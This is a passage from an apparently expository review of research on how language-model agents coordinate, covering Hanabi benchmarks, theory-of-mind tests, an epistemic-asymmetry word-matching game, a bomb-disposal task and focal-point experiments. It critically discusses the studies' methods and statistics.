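Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini grade the notes from five-player games from 0 to 1 against the engine's correct record. Grok-3-mini's notes averaged 0.459 and o4-mini's own averaged 0.252, which fits the larger drop in o4-mini's game score. Both models scored higher on the accuracy of their deductions (0.571 and 0.325) than on carrying information over from earlier turns (0.391 and 0.202).

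In one of the printed examples, o4-mini failed to keep a deduction it had made. On turn 10, it correctly noted that its first card was neither yellow nor a 2. Before its next turn, another player gave it a hint about red that did not include that card, so the card could only be green, white or blue, with rank 1, 3, 4 or 5. In its new notes, o4-mini removed red but listed yellow and 2 as possible again, even though its earlier, correct notes were in the prompt.

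The grades are less reliable than this example. The judge gave these notes 0.17 and, among other criticisms, wrongly said that they ignored a discard by the next player. The old notes had nothing specific about any of that player's cards, so shifting the cards one place changed nothing, and o4-mini had correctly marked the newly drawn card as blue. Ramesh and colleagues had the correct record for every card, so a program could have counted the errors exactly.

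### Having the information and misusing it

The additional information in Sherlock made most of the weaker models worse. Every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3 scored lower than in Watson. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points on average, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and the GPT-4.1 models lost 2.4. The longer instructions are a more likely cause than the deductions. Ramesh and colleagues observe that these models could handle simple rules such as "always play the safe move" but became confused when they had to calculate probabilities.

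In one Sherlock game, a non-reasoning model knew that it held the yellow 5 and that the yellow stack had only reached 2. The team had two lives left. The model played the card anyway and gave it the highest rating of all its moves because the card was known. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that an instruction to save 5s kept the model from discarding the card, so it played it instead. The model's written reasons point to a simpler explanation, that it confused knowing a card with being able to play it. Either way, the model failed to apply a basic rule of the game, and the mistake had nothing to do with memory or the partner.

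Reasoning models do not necessarily use the deductions either. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. One prompt came from *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning and social-reasoning tests that includes Hanabi.

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watson | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench prompt, which includes the engine's deductions | 14.5 |
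| SPIN-Bench prompt without the deductions | 15.4 |
| Sherlock: deductions plus an instruction to calculate probabilities | 16.1 |

Removing the deductions raised the score slightly, so Grok-3-mini was probably making little use of them. It scored highest when the prompt included the deductions and also asked for probabilities. Ramesh and colleagues take this to mean that the model needed encouragement to use the deductions, but they did not report a version that asked for probabilities without supplying deductions, so the request may have helped on its own. Sherlock also added the number of copies of each card and a notice of the final round. All of these results come from a single deal, and one Watson game that ended with 3 points lowered the Watson average from 13.2 to 12.2.

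These results also make the drop in Mycroft harder to explain, since Grok-3-mini lost 2.1 points without the engine's deductions but seems to have hardly used them. One possible reason is that the shortened SPIN-Bench prompt still listed which hints each partner had received, while Mycroft does not. Ramesh and colleagues found that agents repeat hints when they cannot see what their partners already know. Some of the points lost in Mycroft may therefore come from losing track of the partner's knowledge rather than from missing deductions about the agent's own cards.

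Another experiment tested whether the mistakes were chance slips. Grok-3-mini answered each turn five times and chose among its own answers. With the Watson prompt, this added about 1.5 points on average, but nothing in two-player games. With the Sherlock prompt, it added 0.1 points, because the five answers were usually nearly the same. So once the model had good information, most of its mistakes seem to have been misjudgements it would make again.

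Ramesh and colleagues then split the work among several agents with different roles. One agent looked back at past moves and guessed what its teammates intended. With this role included, scores in two-player games varied widely. One game reached 23 points, about the level of the specialised agents, but a few ended below 10. The researchers removed the role from two-player games. Guessing teammates' intentions can clearly help in Hanabi, but a wrong guess can do more harm than not guessing at all.

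### Grading whether a partner understood a hint

Game scores show only indirectly whether players understand each other. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this understanding directly by having agents write down their thoughts each time one gave a hint. They tested 14 models in five-player teams, with 30 to 50 games per model.

Suppose Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is red because she wants him to play it. Three statements go on record:

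- Ann's reason for the hint, "his red card is playable now".
- Ann's prediction of how Ben will take it, "he will play the red card".
- Ben's own interpretation, for example "she wants me to keep this card".

After the game, another language model compares the statements and scores them from 0 to 10. The first-order theory-of-mind score measures how well Ben's interpretation matches Ann's reason, and the second-order score measures how well Ann predicted Ben's interpretation. Both would be low here. If Ann had expected Ben to misunderstand her, the second-order score would have been high even though the hint failed.

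Models that scored higher on theory of mind also tended to score higher in the game. The correlation was 0.76 for first-order and 0.58 for second-order theory of mind. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more for collaboration than predicting how the partner will interpret you.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The correlations come from 14 pairs of averages, one pair per model. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first-order correlation and from about 0.07 to 0.85 for the second-order correlation, so they overlap widely.

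As with LLM-Coordination's correlations, general ability could also explain the link. Stronger models write clearer explanations, and a judge that prefers those would give them higher marks even if they understood their partners no better. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the marks depend on the judge's own reasoning and may be biased. Agreement is also a flawed measure because players can agree on something false. If Ann and Ben share a mistaken belief about which card is playable, their matching statements get a high mark, but they lose a life when they play the card.

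A model can score higher on theory of mind than another and still play Hanabi worse. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 81.74 out of 100 on first-order and 69.79 on second-order theory of mind, while the reasoning model Qwen3-30B scored 72.60 and 54.47. Yet in the game, Qwen3-30B averaged 4.9 of the possible 25 points and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.8. If the theory-of-mind scores are accurate, Llama's players understood each other's hints fairly well, and something else caused their low game scores.

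A stronger test would change only how well an agent understands its partner and measure the effect on the game score. Agashe and colleagues came closer to this by removing GPT-4-turbo's theory-of-mind step, but that step also helped the model choose its own hints.

### Adding a stronger teammate

In a smaller experiment under the Mycroft condition, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents. All-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3 and all-Grok-3-mini teams 14.9, and the mixed teams scored in between. In five-player teams, the Grok-3-mini agent raised the score by about 1.7 points even though it took only a fifth of the turns.

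These models did not fail with an unfamiliar partner as the reinforcement-learning agents of Hu and colleagues had. They had little chance to develop a private code because they had not trained on Hanabi with copies of themselves before the test. But the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary. They also saw models adopt different strategies from the same instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then became cautious, while Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives.

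### Training a small model on other models' games

If a team fails because its members lack an ability, training might supply it. Ramesh and colleagues published two datasets for this purpose. HanabiLogs contains 1,520 games with the prompts and the models' answers. HanabiRewards contains 560 games in which a language model rated every legal move from −1 to 1. The researchers used both datasets to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is very small by current standards.

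Before training, the model misunderstood the premise of Hanabi, which is that players cannot see their own cards. In one opening position, its partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1, both playable. The model considered a hint about 1s but rejected it as redundant because the partner would "already know that from their own hand". It gave a useless hint about 3s instead.

Ramesh and colleagues first trained the model to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini. In the same position, it now gave the hint about 1s, and its partner played one of them. Its explanation still included the false claim that the hint would mark exactly one card. Imitation raised its average score by only about 1 point.

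Reinforcement learning on the move ratings raised scores much more. The average rose by 7.5 points in Sherlock, from about 4.8 to 12.3, and by 6.6 in Mycroft, from about 1.7 to 8.3. That put the small model 4.2 points ahead of GPT-4.1 in Sherlock and around 3 behind o4-mini in both conditions. Ramesh and colleagues tested it on five deals that were not in its training data.

The rewards came from o3's ratings, so the model was learning to choose moves that o3 considered good. This is closer to teaching than to discovery through play, which helps explain why so few games were enough. For comparison, Ramesh and colleagues trained a conventional reinforcement-learning agent from scratch on 64,000 games for each team size, and its best average over a stretch of training was about 6.4.

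Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. In a group guessing game, where ten agents must make their numbers add up to a hidden target, the win rate rose from 61.0% to 73.0%, and from 60.5% to 71.5% in a repeat of the test. Each figure is based on 200 games, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. Ramesh and colleagues see them as a sign of better cooperation in general. But the model also improved from 37.2% to 43.6% on questions about the order of events in very long texts, a task that involves no partner. It may instead have learned to keep track of what happened earlier, which would also help in the guessing game.

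### One model with very different scores

DeepSeek-R1's two-player score of 6.0 in SPIN-Bench, against 14.2 in Ramesh and colleagues' games, looks odd even beside SPIN-Bench's own figures.

| Model in SPIN-Bench | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

Adding a third player should not raise R1's score by ten points. Yao and colleagues call R1's performance erratic and attribute it to insufficient strategic reasoning. A small number of games is at least as likely a cause, since one or two early defeats can then lower an average sharply. Nearly all the Hanabi averages in their main table are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with five games per setting. R1's average of 11.3 is an exception that would fit three or four games.

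The prompt probably isn't the cause, since Grok-3-mini did better with the SPIN-Bench prompt than with Watson, but the handling of invalid answers might be. In SPIN-Bench, a model that proposes more than ten illegal moves loses. Ramesh and colleagues report that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, and they recommend software that asks again or resumes the game from the last valid move. If R1 lost games this way, its score of 6 partly reflects formatting errors.

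In a third study, Liang and colleagues give R1 a score of 30 on a 100-point scale in five-player games, equal to 7.5 out of 25, compared with 13.0 in SPIN-Bench. Their games were unusually short, with an average of 26 rounds for R1. A five-player game starts with 30 cards in the deck and players draw at most one per turn, so the deck cannot run out in 26 turns. If a round is one turn, many of these games must have ended early, either because the team lost all its lives or because of some limit on length. One can learn little about a model from a Hanabi score without knowing the number of games, the prompt and what happens after an invalid answer.

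The human scores also need some caution. Both SPIN-Bench and the study by Ramesh and colleagues took them from BoardGameGeek, a website where players record their own games. SPIN-Bench collected 54,977 games and found that none of its models came near the lowest quarter of human scores. Ramesh and colleagues collected 80,699, and their best models reached the top of that quarter but not the human median. People who record their Hanabi games online are likely to be keener than average, and they may be more inclined to record good games.

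All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and an earlier version of the study, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?* (2025), covered the same ones. There seem to be no published full-game scores for models released in 2026. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a regularly updated ranking of language models in ten games, including chess and poker, but not Hanabi. Hayler and colleagues tested the somewhat newer Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 in a reduced Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. In one game printed in the paper, the pair lost that life because they interpreted the same hint by different conventions.

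## Keeping track of what the partner knows

To read a hint in Hanabi, a player has to know the rules, remember earlier hints, weigh risks and consider what its partner knows. A matching game can test the last of these skills while requiring almost none of the others. The experimenters decide what each agent knows about the other, and the sensible choice depends on that knowledge.

### Answering a question and making a choice

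Most tests of theory of mind in language models use stories. In the best known, the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts an object in one place and leaves the room, and someone moves it while she is away. The model has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. To get this right by reasoning, the model must distinguish Sally's outdated belief from the object's true location.

Stories of this kind are common in training text, so a model may be recognizing the pattern. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Tomer Ullman in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly inferred that this person would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 did not account for the person no longer having a false belief. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) also points out that the model usually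 reads the whole story, which makes it hard to tell whether an answer is based on the character's belief or on everything in the story.

A model that correctly predicts another player's move may not use the prediction when it acts. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time. It would have fallen 0.12 points per round short of the optimum if it had played the best reply to its own predictions. It fell 0.86 short, not much better than the 1.0 expected from random play.

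*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) finds a similar gap in some models newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. In its text game, the model watches people move objects between containers and sometimes leave the room. It can then give up half a point to tell its teammate what a container holds. The team earns a point if the teammate later names the contents correctly, so telling is worthwhile only when the teammate's belief is false. When asked directly, models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning identified the content of a false belief 99.7% of the time. But they chose the right action in only 64% of the scenarios that mixed true and false beliefs, where always choosing the same action would be right half the time. When models could reason first, the best were nearly perfect.

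Acting well does not prove that a model has tracked its partner's knowledge either, because an agent can sometimes reach the goal without knowing what its partners know. In *EnactToM*, the household benchmark, the questions about partners' knowledge and the physical goals measure different things. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro correctly answered 61% of these questions in cooperative tasks but completed only 8% of the tasks. On the standard set, it correctly answered 35% of the questions and completed 53% of the tasks.

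A good matching game reduces both problems. The model has to act on its inference, and the experimenters can change what the partner knows without changing the options, so a memorized answer that works in one version may fail in the next.

### A tailor, a surgeon and four words

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) presents a game built on this principle, the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. "Epistemic" means concerning knowledge, and a Schelling point is another name for a focal point. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win only if they choose the same word.

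In one scenario, one agent is a tailor and the other a surgeon. The words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". "Fabric" is linked mainly to the tailor, "scalpel" mainly to the surgeon, "stitches" to both, and "bicycle" to neither. The agents don't see how the words are classified, but they know exactly who knows whose profession.

| Condition | What the tailor knows | What the surgeon knows | Expected word |
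|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | The partner is a surgeon and knows it is playing with a tailor | The partner is a tailor and knows it is playing with a surgeon | Stitches |
| Asymmetric | The partner is a surgeon, but does not know the tailor's profession | Nothing about the partner's profession, but the partner knows the surgeon's | Scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Neither agent knows the other's profession | Neither agent knows the other's profession | Bicycle |

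When both agents know both professions, they could match on "fabric" or "scalpel", but they have no reason to favour one profession over the other. "Stitches" fits both professions, so they don't have to choose between them.

When only the tailor knows both professions, the surgeon has no particular reason to think of tailoring. But the surgeon knows that its partner knows its profession, so it can expect the partner to predict "scalpel". The tailor, knowing that the surgeon is unaware of its partner's profession, should choose "scalpel" rather than "fabric".

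When the tailor and the surgeon don't know each other's professions, neither can expect its partner to think of the word related to its own job ("fabric" for the tailor, "scalpel" for the surgeon). Rocca and colleagues argue that both should ignore their professions and choose the neutral word, "bicycle".

An agent that always chose its own profession's word would never match its copy. In the asymmetric condition, however, the surgeon is expected to choose its own profession's word, so an agent with this habit would play the surgeon correctly without considering its partner. Wrong answers in that condition therefore usually come from the tailor.

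### How the models did

Rocca and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt. In the direct version, they asked the model only for a word. In another, they told it to think step by step first. In the strategic version, they told it to think about what the partner would do, given what each knew about the other. Each of the 14 models played 90 games, one for each combination of ten scenarios, three conditions and three prompt versions, making 1,260 games in total.

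Gemini 3.1 Pro matched on the expected word in nearly 100% of the games in the symmetric and asymmetric conditions with every prompt. Most of the other models missed the expected word in more than half of the symmetric games. In the asymmetric condition, they matched on it about 20% to 30% of the time, mostly because the better-informed agent chose its own word or the shared one.

The zero-knowledge condition was the hardest. Most models almost always failed with the direct and step-by-step prompts, and with the strategic prompt they coordinated in only about 10% to 30% of games. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without the strategic prompt.

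These rates are low, but 20% on the expected word is still above chance. Two agents choosing at random would match 25% of the time, but they would match on one particular word only 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%, of the time. The figures are also imprecise, because each model played only ten games per condition and prompt. If a model matches in three of ten games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Two of the ten scenarios are also nearly the same. Both pair a tailor with a surgeon, and they differ only in the neutral word and in whether they use "stitches" or "stitch".

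Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models handle the task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only full-size frontier model they tested. The others were a lighter Gemini model and 12 open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters. Ten of the 14 models came from Google, where the researchers work. The results show a large difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and much smaller models, but they can't show how other companies' leading models would do.

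### Treating private knowledge as shared

To find out why pairs failed, Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the models' written reasoning and mark errors from a fixed list. In the asymmetric condition, the most common errors were ignoring what the prompt said about the partner's knowledge or getting it wrong. Models seldom made mistakes about their own knowledge.

In one example, a tailor's prompt states that the surgeon does not know the tailor's profession. The model writes that the surgeon does know, and chooses "fabric". It treats information that only one agent has as if both had it. In another example, from the zero-knowledge condition, a carpenter chooses "sawdust" as the word most recognizably connected with its work, although its partner, a pianist, does not know that it is playing with a carpenter.

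Choosing one's own word in this way was the most common error in the zero-knowledge condition, and it often occurred with a mistake about what the partner knew. The two errors may have the same cause. A model that has just read "you are a carpenter" may treat "sawdust" as the obvious word without taking into account that the prompt made it obvious.

Agents can underestimate what their partners know as well as overestimate it. In Ackerman's game, models that could not reason first often paid to tell a teammate something the teammate already knew. In *EnactToM*, a manual audit of 40 failures found seven cases in which an agent passed on a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. It also found eight in which an agent completed an action but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it knew. In these cases, the agent may have assumed that its partner already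 had the information, or it may have failed to see that the information mattered.

Models also failed in the symmetric condition, where both agents knew everything, but their errors were different. Some made odd word associations, and some invented goals, such as being original. One tailor misread the shared goal as a contest, calling its partner "my opponent" and expecting it to avoid obvious words. The tailor then reasoned that surgeons work with tissues, which are a kind of fabric, and chose "fabric".

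### Matches that do not count

The payoff depends only on whether the words match. If both agents choose "stitches" in the zero-knowledge condition, they win just as they would with "bicycle", but Rocca and colleagues count this as an unexpected match and call such matches "accidental". A pair that chose "stitches" every time would win in all three conditions but be credited with an expected match in only one. The expected-word score therefore measures agreement with the researchers' reasoning as well as coordination.

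Other reasoning is also sensible, because both agents see all four words and can infer a lot from them. In one printed trace from the zero-knowledge condition, a model playing the tailor pairs "fabric" with "stitches" and "scalpel" with "stitches", then chooses "bicycle" as the odd one out. The same pairings would also support choosing "stitches", the only word in both pairs. A surgeon could even guess from the list that its partner probably works with fabric. So a match on "stitches" may be luck or the result of careful reasoning about a different focal point.

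Rocca and colleagues report many failed games in which models correctly tracked both agents' knowledge, and they attribute these failures to a weakness in turning correct inferences into actions. In some of these games, however, both agents may have reasoned well but settled on different sensible words, which would be miscoordination in the strict sense rather than a lack of ability.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and chose which words "belong" to each profession. This may have given it an advantage, because another copy of it is likely to make the same associations. Some of the links are less obvious, such as "school" for a marine biologist and a mathematics teacher, or "hammer" for a carpenter and a pianist. Rocca and colleagues plan to check the associations more strictly in future work. They have not yet tested people on the task, so nobody knows whether most people would choose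 "bicycle" when neither player knows the other's profession.

Gemini's grading affects the error analysis but not the match rates, because comparing word choices requires no judge. Rocca and colleagues found the grades reliable on inspection but did not measure how well they agreed with human grades. The hand-graded examples given to Gemini are also debatable. In one symmetric game, a surgeon chose "scalpel" because the tailor knew the surgeon's profession and would probably think of the word. The researchers marked this reasoning as inconsistent with the prompt. The strategy was risky, but the surgeon was right about what the tailor knew.

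The main pattern partly holds despite these objections. Two copies of the same model should have similar associations, which should make matching easier, but most models still often failed. When the tailor claims that an uninformed partner knows its profession, it also contradicts the prompt, regardless of which word it should have chosen.

### Three agents and five bombs

The idea of helping agents by writing down what they believe predates this game. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) puts three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, in a text-based bomb-disposal task with a shared score. The agents search five connected rooms for five bombs and defuse each one by cutting its coloured wires in the right order. Each agent carries cutters for two of the three colours, so some bombs need more than one agent.

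Each agent sees only the room it is in, but always knows where its teammates are. It learns what a teammate has done or found only if that teammate tells it, and every message goes to the whole team. Each correct cut is worth 10 points and there are nine to make, so the maximum score is 90. A game stops after 30 rounds.

The models of the time could take in little text, so the agents kept only the rules and the last two rounds of play. In one condition, Li and colleagues also had each GPT-4 agent keep a written record and update it after every observation. The record listed the agent's location, the connections between rooms, what the agent knew about each bomb, its teammates' locations and tools, and the available actions.

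| Team | Average score | Rounds needed | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with written record | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 90 | 11.0 | Not reported |
| Central planner with full information | 90 | 6.0 | Not reported |
| Random actions | 38 | 30.0 | Not reported |

The record cut the time GPT-4 needed from 28.3 rounds to 12.3, close to that of the agents trained for 45 million steps. ChatGPT was hardly better than random play. Li and colleagues ran only three trials per condition, but GPT-4's improvement is much larger than the variation between trials.

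Without the record, agents often tried to enter rooms that were not next to theirs or use tools they did not have, although the prompt contained this information. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents overlooked it because it was far from the question at the end of the prompt. The agents also hallucinated, stating things with no basis in what they had seen. Some searched for bombs the team had already defused, or announced a wire sequence without inspecting the bomb. When an agent sent such a claim to the others, the whole team could act on it.

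During play, Li and colleagues also asked the agents what they knew, what a teammate knew (first-order theory of mind), and what a teammate knew about the agent's own knowledge (second-order). Human annotators, who could see the whole game, graded the answers.

| Correct answers about | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own knowledge | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
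| A teammate's knowledge (first-order) | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| What a teammate knew of the agent's knowledge (second-order) | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The agents improved most at assessing what they knew themselves and what their teammates knew. But the record described the rooms, bombs and tools and had no section on teammates' knowledge, which Li and colleagues name as a possible extension. GPT-4 probably judged its teammates' knowledge better because it had a clearer picture of the game. The record also repeated some of the rules close to the question, so not all of the improvement in play came from better memory.

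The percentages are hard to compare with chance. The questions are yes-or-no ("Does player Bravo know the sequence of bomb 2?"), so ChatGPT's 11.6% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. ChatGPT may have kept giving the same wrong answer, or the annotators may have also required a correct explanation.

Agents had the most trouble with false messages. In one game, Alpha told the team it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach from its position. Li and colleagues then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. Alpha replied that Charlie might assume Alpha would eventually find out. It overlooked that it had never reached the room and that Charlie could tell this from Alpha's location. To answer correctly, Alpha had to keep track separately of what it had said, what had happened and what Charlie could infer.

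### What records and prompts repair

A record of who knows what can help models avoid many errors in choosing an action. When Ackerman replaced the story with an explicit list of what each player knew, models that had to answer without first reasoning improved from 64% to 97% in the scenarios with true and false beliefs. So they could choose the right action once they had the information in a usable form. But Ackerman supplied a correct list, whereas an agent in a real task has to write its own.

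*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tried to separate the effect of a record's format from that of the reasoning behind it. Its GPT-4o agents kept beliefs in a symbolic notation and inferred their partners' intentions. Replacing the notation with ordinary language lowered performance slightly, while removing the inference about partners lowered it severely.

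A wrong or outdated record may not help. Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, gave models records of what each Hanabi player knew. In one position, a player had to see that its partner's hint referred to a card it should not play yet. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a weak model, chose the expected action 80% of the time with a correct record, 12.5% with an outdated one, 4% with a false one and 10% with none. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 20% whatever the record contained. It reached 100% only when software used the record to pick three possible actions for it to choose from, which left the model much less to work out.

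Those figures come from a single position whose expected action was "wait", which Hanabi's rules do not allow. In ten full games per condition, Llama 3.1 70B scored 4.5 points with a record and 3.4 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Prompts that ask a model to consider its partner have narrower effects. In Rocca and colleagues' task, the strategic prompt helped most in the zero-knowledge condition, where models otherwise fell back on their own professions. But weaker models often responded by reasoning more about the partner in ways that contradicted the prompt. Asking for explicit reasoning also tended to reduce unexpected matches and only sometimes increased expected ones, so pairs won less often when expected matches did not increase.

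*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) likewise reports a large gap between how models with improved theory of mind perform on story tests and in live interaction. In longer tasks, an agent also has to notice when its picture of the partner has changed enough to require a new plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) studies this in Overcooked, where an agent may correctly see that its partner has switched tasks but still follow its old plan. The paper's agent drops its plan only when the partner's actions contradict what it believed the partner was doing. Simpler replanning rules could earn a similar reward, but they made the agent replan more than 100 times per game.

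## Settling on the same choice: focal points and repeated play

In Rocca and colleagues' word game, each agent has to allow for the other knowing different things. Agents that know the same facts can still fail to match, as in the two-lever game. To match, they can each look for an option that stands out or, over many rounds, rely on what has worked before.

### What makes an option stand out

Suppose two people each choose a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time, but people often do better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to such choices, which are called focal points.

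In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared the focal points of people and language models. They considered four properties that can make an option stand out: being the only one with some feature, the only one without it, the one in the middle, or the one at an extreme. In one of their questions, the options are Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, which stands out as the only one outside the United States. In another, the options are champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and "win nothing", which is the only one without a reward.

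These properties can favour different options in the same list, so the players also need to share a sense of which property matters most. Aharon and colleagues describe this by grouping options that seem equally salient. If exactly one option is alone in its group, like the single 0.9 lever in Hu and colleagues' game, both players can choose it. If several options are alone in their groups, the players also have to rank the same one highest. Their choices may not match if, for example, one player finds Florida most striking and the other Ontario.

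### The coordination index

To measure how well a group matches, researchers use the coordination index. It is the probability that two different players, drawn at random from the group, chose the same option. If *n* players choose among *m* options and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, then

coordination index = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose ten players split 7, 2, 1 and 0 over four options. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one player and then another. The seven players on the first option give 7 × 6 = 42 matching draws, the two on the second give 2 × 1 = 2, and the one on the third gives none. The index is therefore 44/90, or about 0.49.

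Random choices match more often with four options than with ten, so researchers multiply the index by the number of options. Here the normalised index is 4 × 44/90, or about 1.96. Random choice gives 1 on average, so these players match about twice as often as they would by chance. If all ten agreed, the score would be 4, since the maximum always equals the number of options.

The index covers agreement within one group only. Like a self-play score, it does not show whether players from two different groups would match.

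### Amsterdam and Nottingham

The human results come from experiments that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010. They asked participants in Amsterdam 14 multiple-choice questions and participants in Nottingham another 14. It is unclear from the description whether about 50 people took part in total or in each city. Aharon and colleagues gave the same questions to more than 20 language models, with three kinds of instruction.

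| Instruction | The player's task | Who earns the points |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | Choose any option | The player, whatever the choice |
| Guess | Guess what a partner will choose | The guesser, if the guess is right |
| Coordinate | Choose the same option as a partner | Both players, if they match |

Only "coordinate" has a shared payoff. "Pick" has no partner, but it is a useful baseline because it shows how often players choose alike without trying to.

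Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orders of the options. The main comparison pools seven open models: three versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-oss in two sizes. Under "pick", the pooled models agreed far more than people did. Under "coordinate", they did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

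Aharon and colleagues also give normalised scores for the Llama and Qwen models separately, averaged over the questions.

| Instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

By these figures, the Llama models beat people in Nottingham as well, and the Qwen models nearly matched them. This conflicts with the paper's statement that people outperform single model families there, so the mixed pool's lower score is the more reliable result.

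Models from one family match more easily because their answers are less varied. They probably share much of their training data and so make similar associations. The index's random pairing also raises a family's score, because about half the pairs in a pool of two models are two answers from the same model, compared with about one in seven in a pool of seven. A family's score is therefore closer to self-play, while the mixed pool's score is closer to cross-play.

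### Where people and models part ways

Three questions produced the largest gaps between people and models in Nottingham. One asked players to choose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. When people had to match a partner, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. On the question about prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

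On the question about states, people chose Florida by a large margin. The models had trouble deciding and almost always chose the first option listed. Aharon and colleagues found the same pattern in the written reasoning of GPT-oss-120B, which often went through long arguments before settling on the first option.

That habit would fail if two partners saw the options in independent random orders, but it may have scored well in this experiment. Suppose a model always picks the first of five options. If the 90 runs used three fixed orders, as the description suggests, two runs have the same order about a third of the time, in which case their choices always match. When the orders differ, they still begin with the same option one time in five. The model would match in about 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2 = 46% of pairs, for a normalised score of 2.3. This is higher than the human average of 2.18 in Nottingham,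 even though the model ignores what the options are. With a new random order for every run, its score would be close to 1.

Aharon and colleagues ran both GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes worsened it. This may be because longer reasoning can turn up more ways for an option to stand out, which gives partners more chances to disagree. In one question, the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, and most people who had to guess a partner's choice took 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. With high reasoning effort and a prompt about Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

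### A prompt about Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. One told models to prefer an option that differed entirely from the others, and another explained and ranked the four focal properties. Neither changed the mixed pool's scores much. The third, which they call "culture", raised the pool's scores to the human level or above in both cities. Under "coordinate", it raised the Llama models' scores from 2.24 to 2.59 in Amsterdam and from 2.50 to 2.66 in Nottingham. It raised the Qwen models' scores from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham.

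With this prompt, models nearly always chose Saturday night on the question about times of the week and scored 4.74 out of 5. The prompt did not help on the question about states. Telling models to choose the most different option worked better there, because they then almost always chose Ontario. They scored 2.86 and people scored 2.88, but people had matched on Florida.

The culture prompt differs from the standard prompt in several ways. The standard prompt describes the model's partner as another language model. The culture prompt for "coordinate" describes the partner as a human from Nottingham, gives the model the same hometown, and instructs it to choose something both of them would like. Every model in the test received the same text, so the prompt itself gave them something in common. Aharon and colleagues suggest such prompts for settings where the other agents are unknown, but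 an unknown agent might not have received the same prompt.

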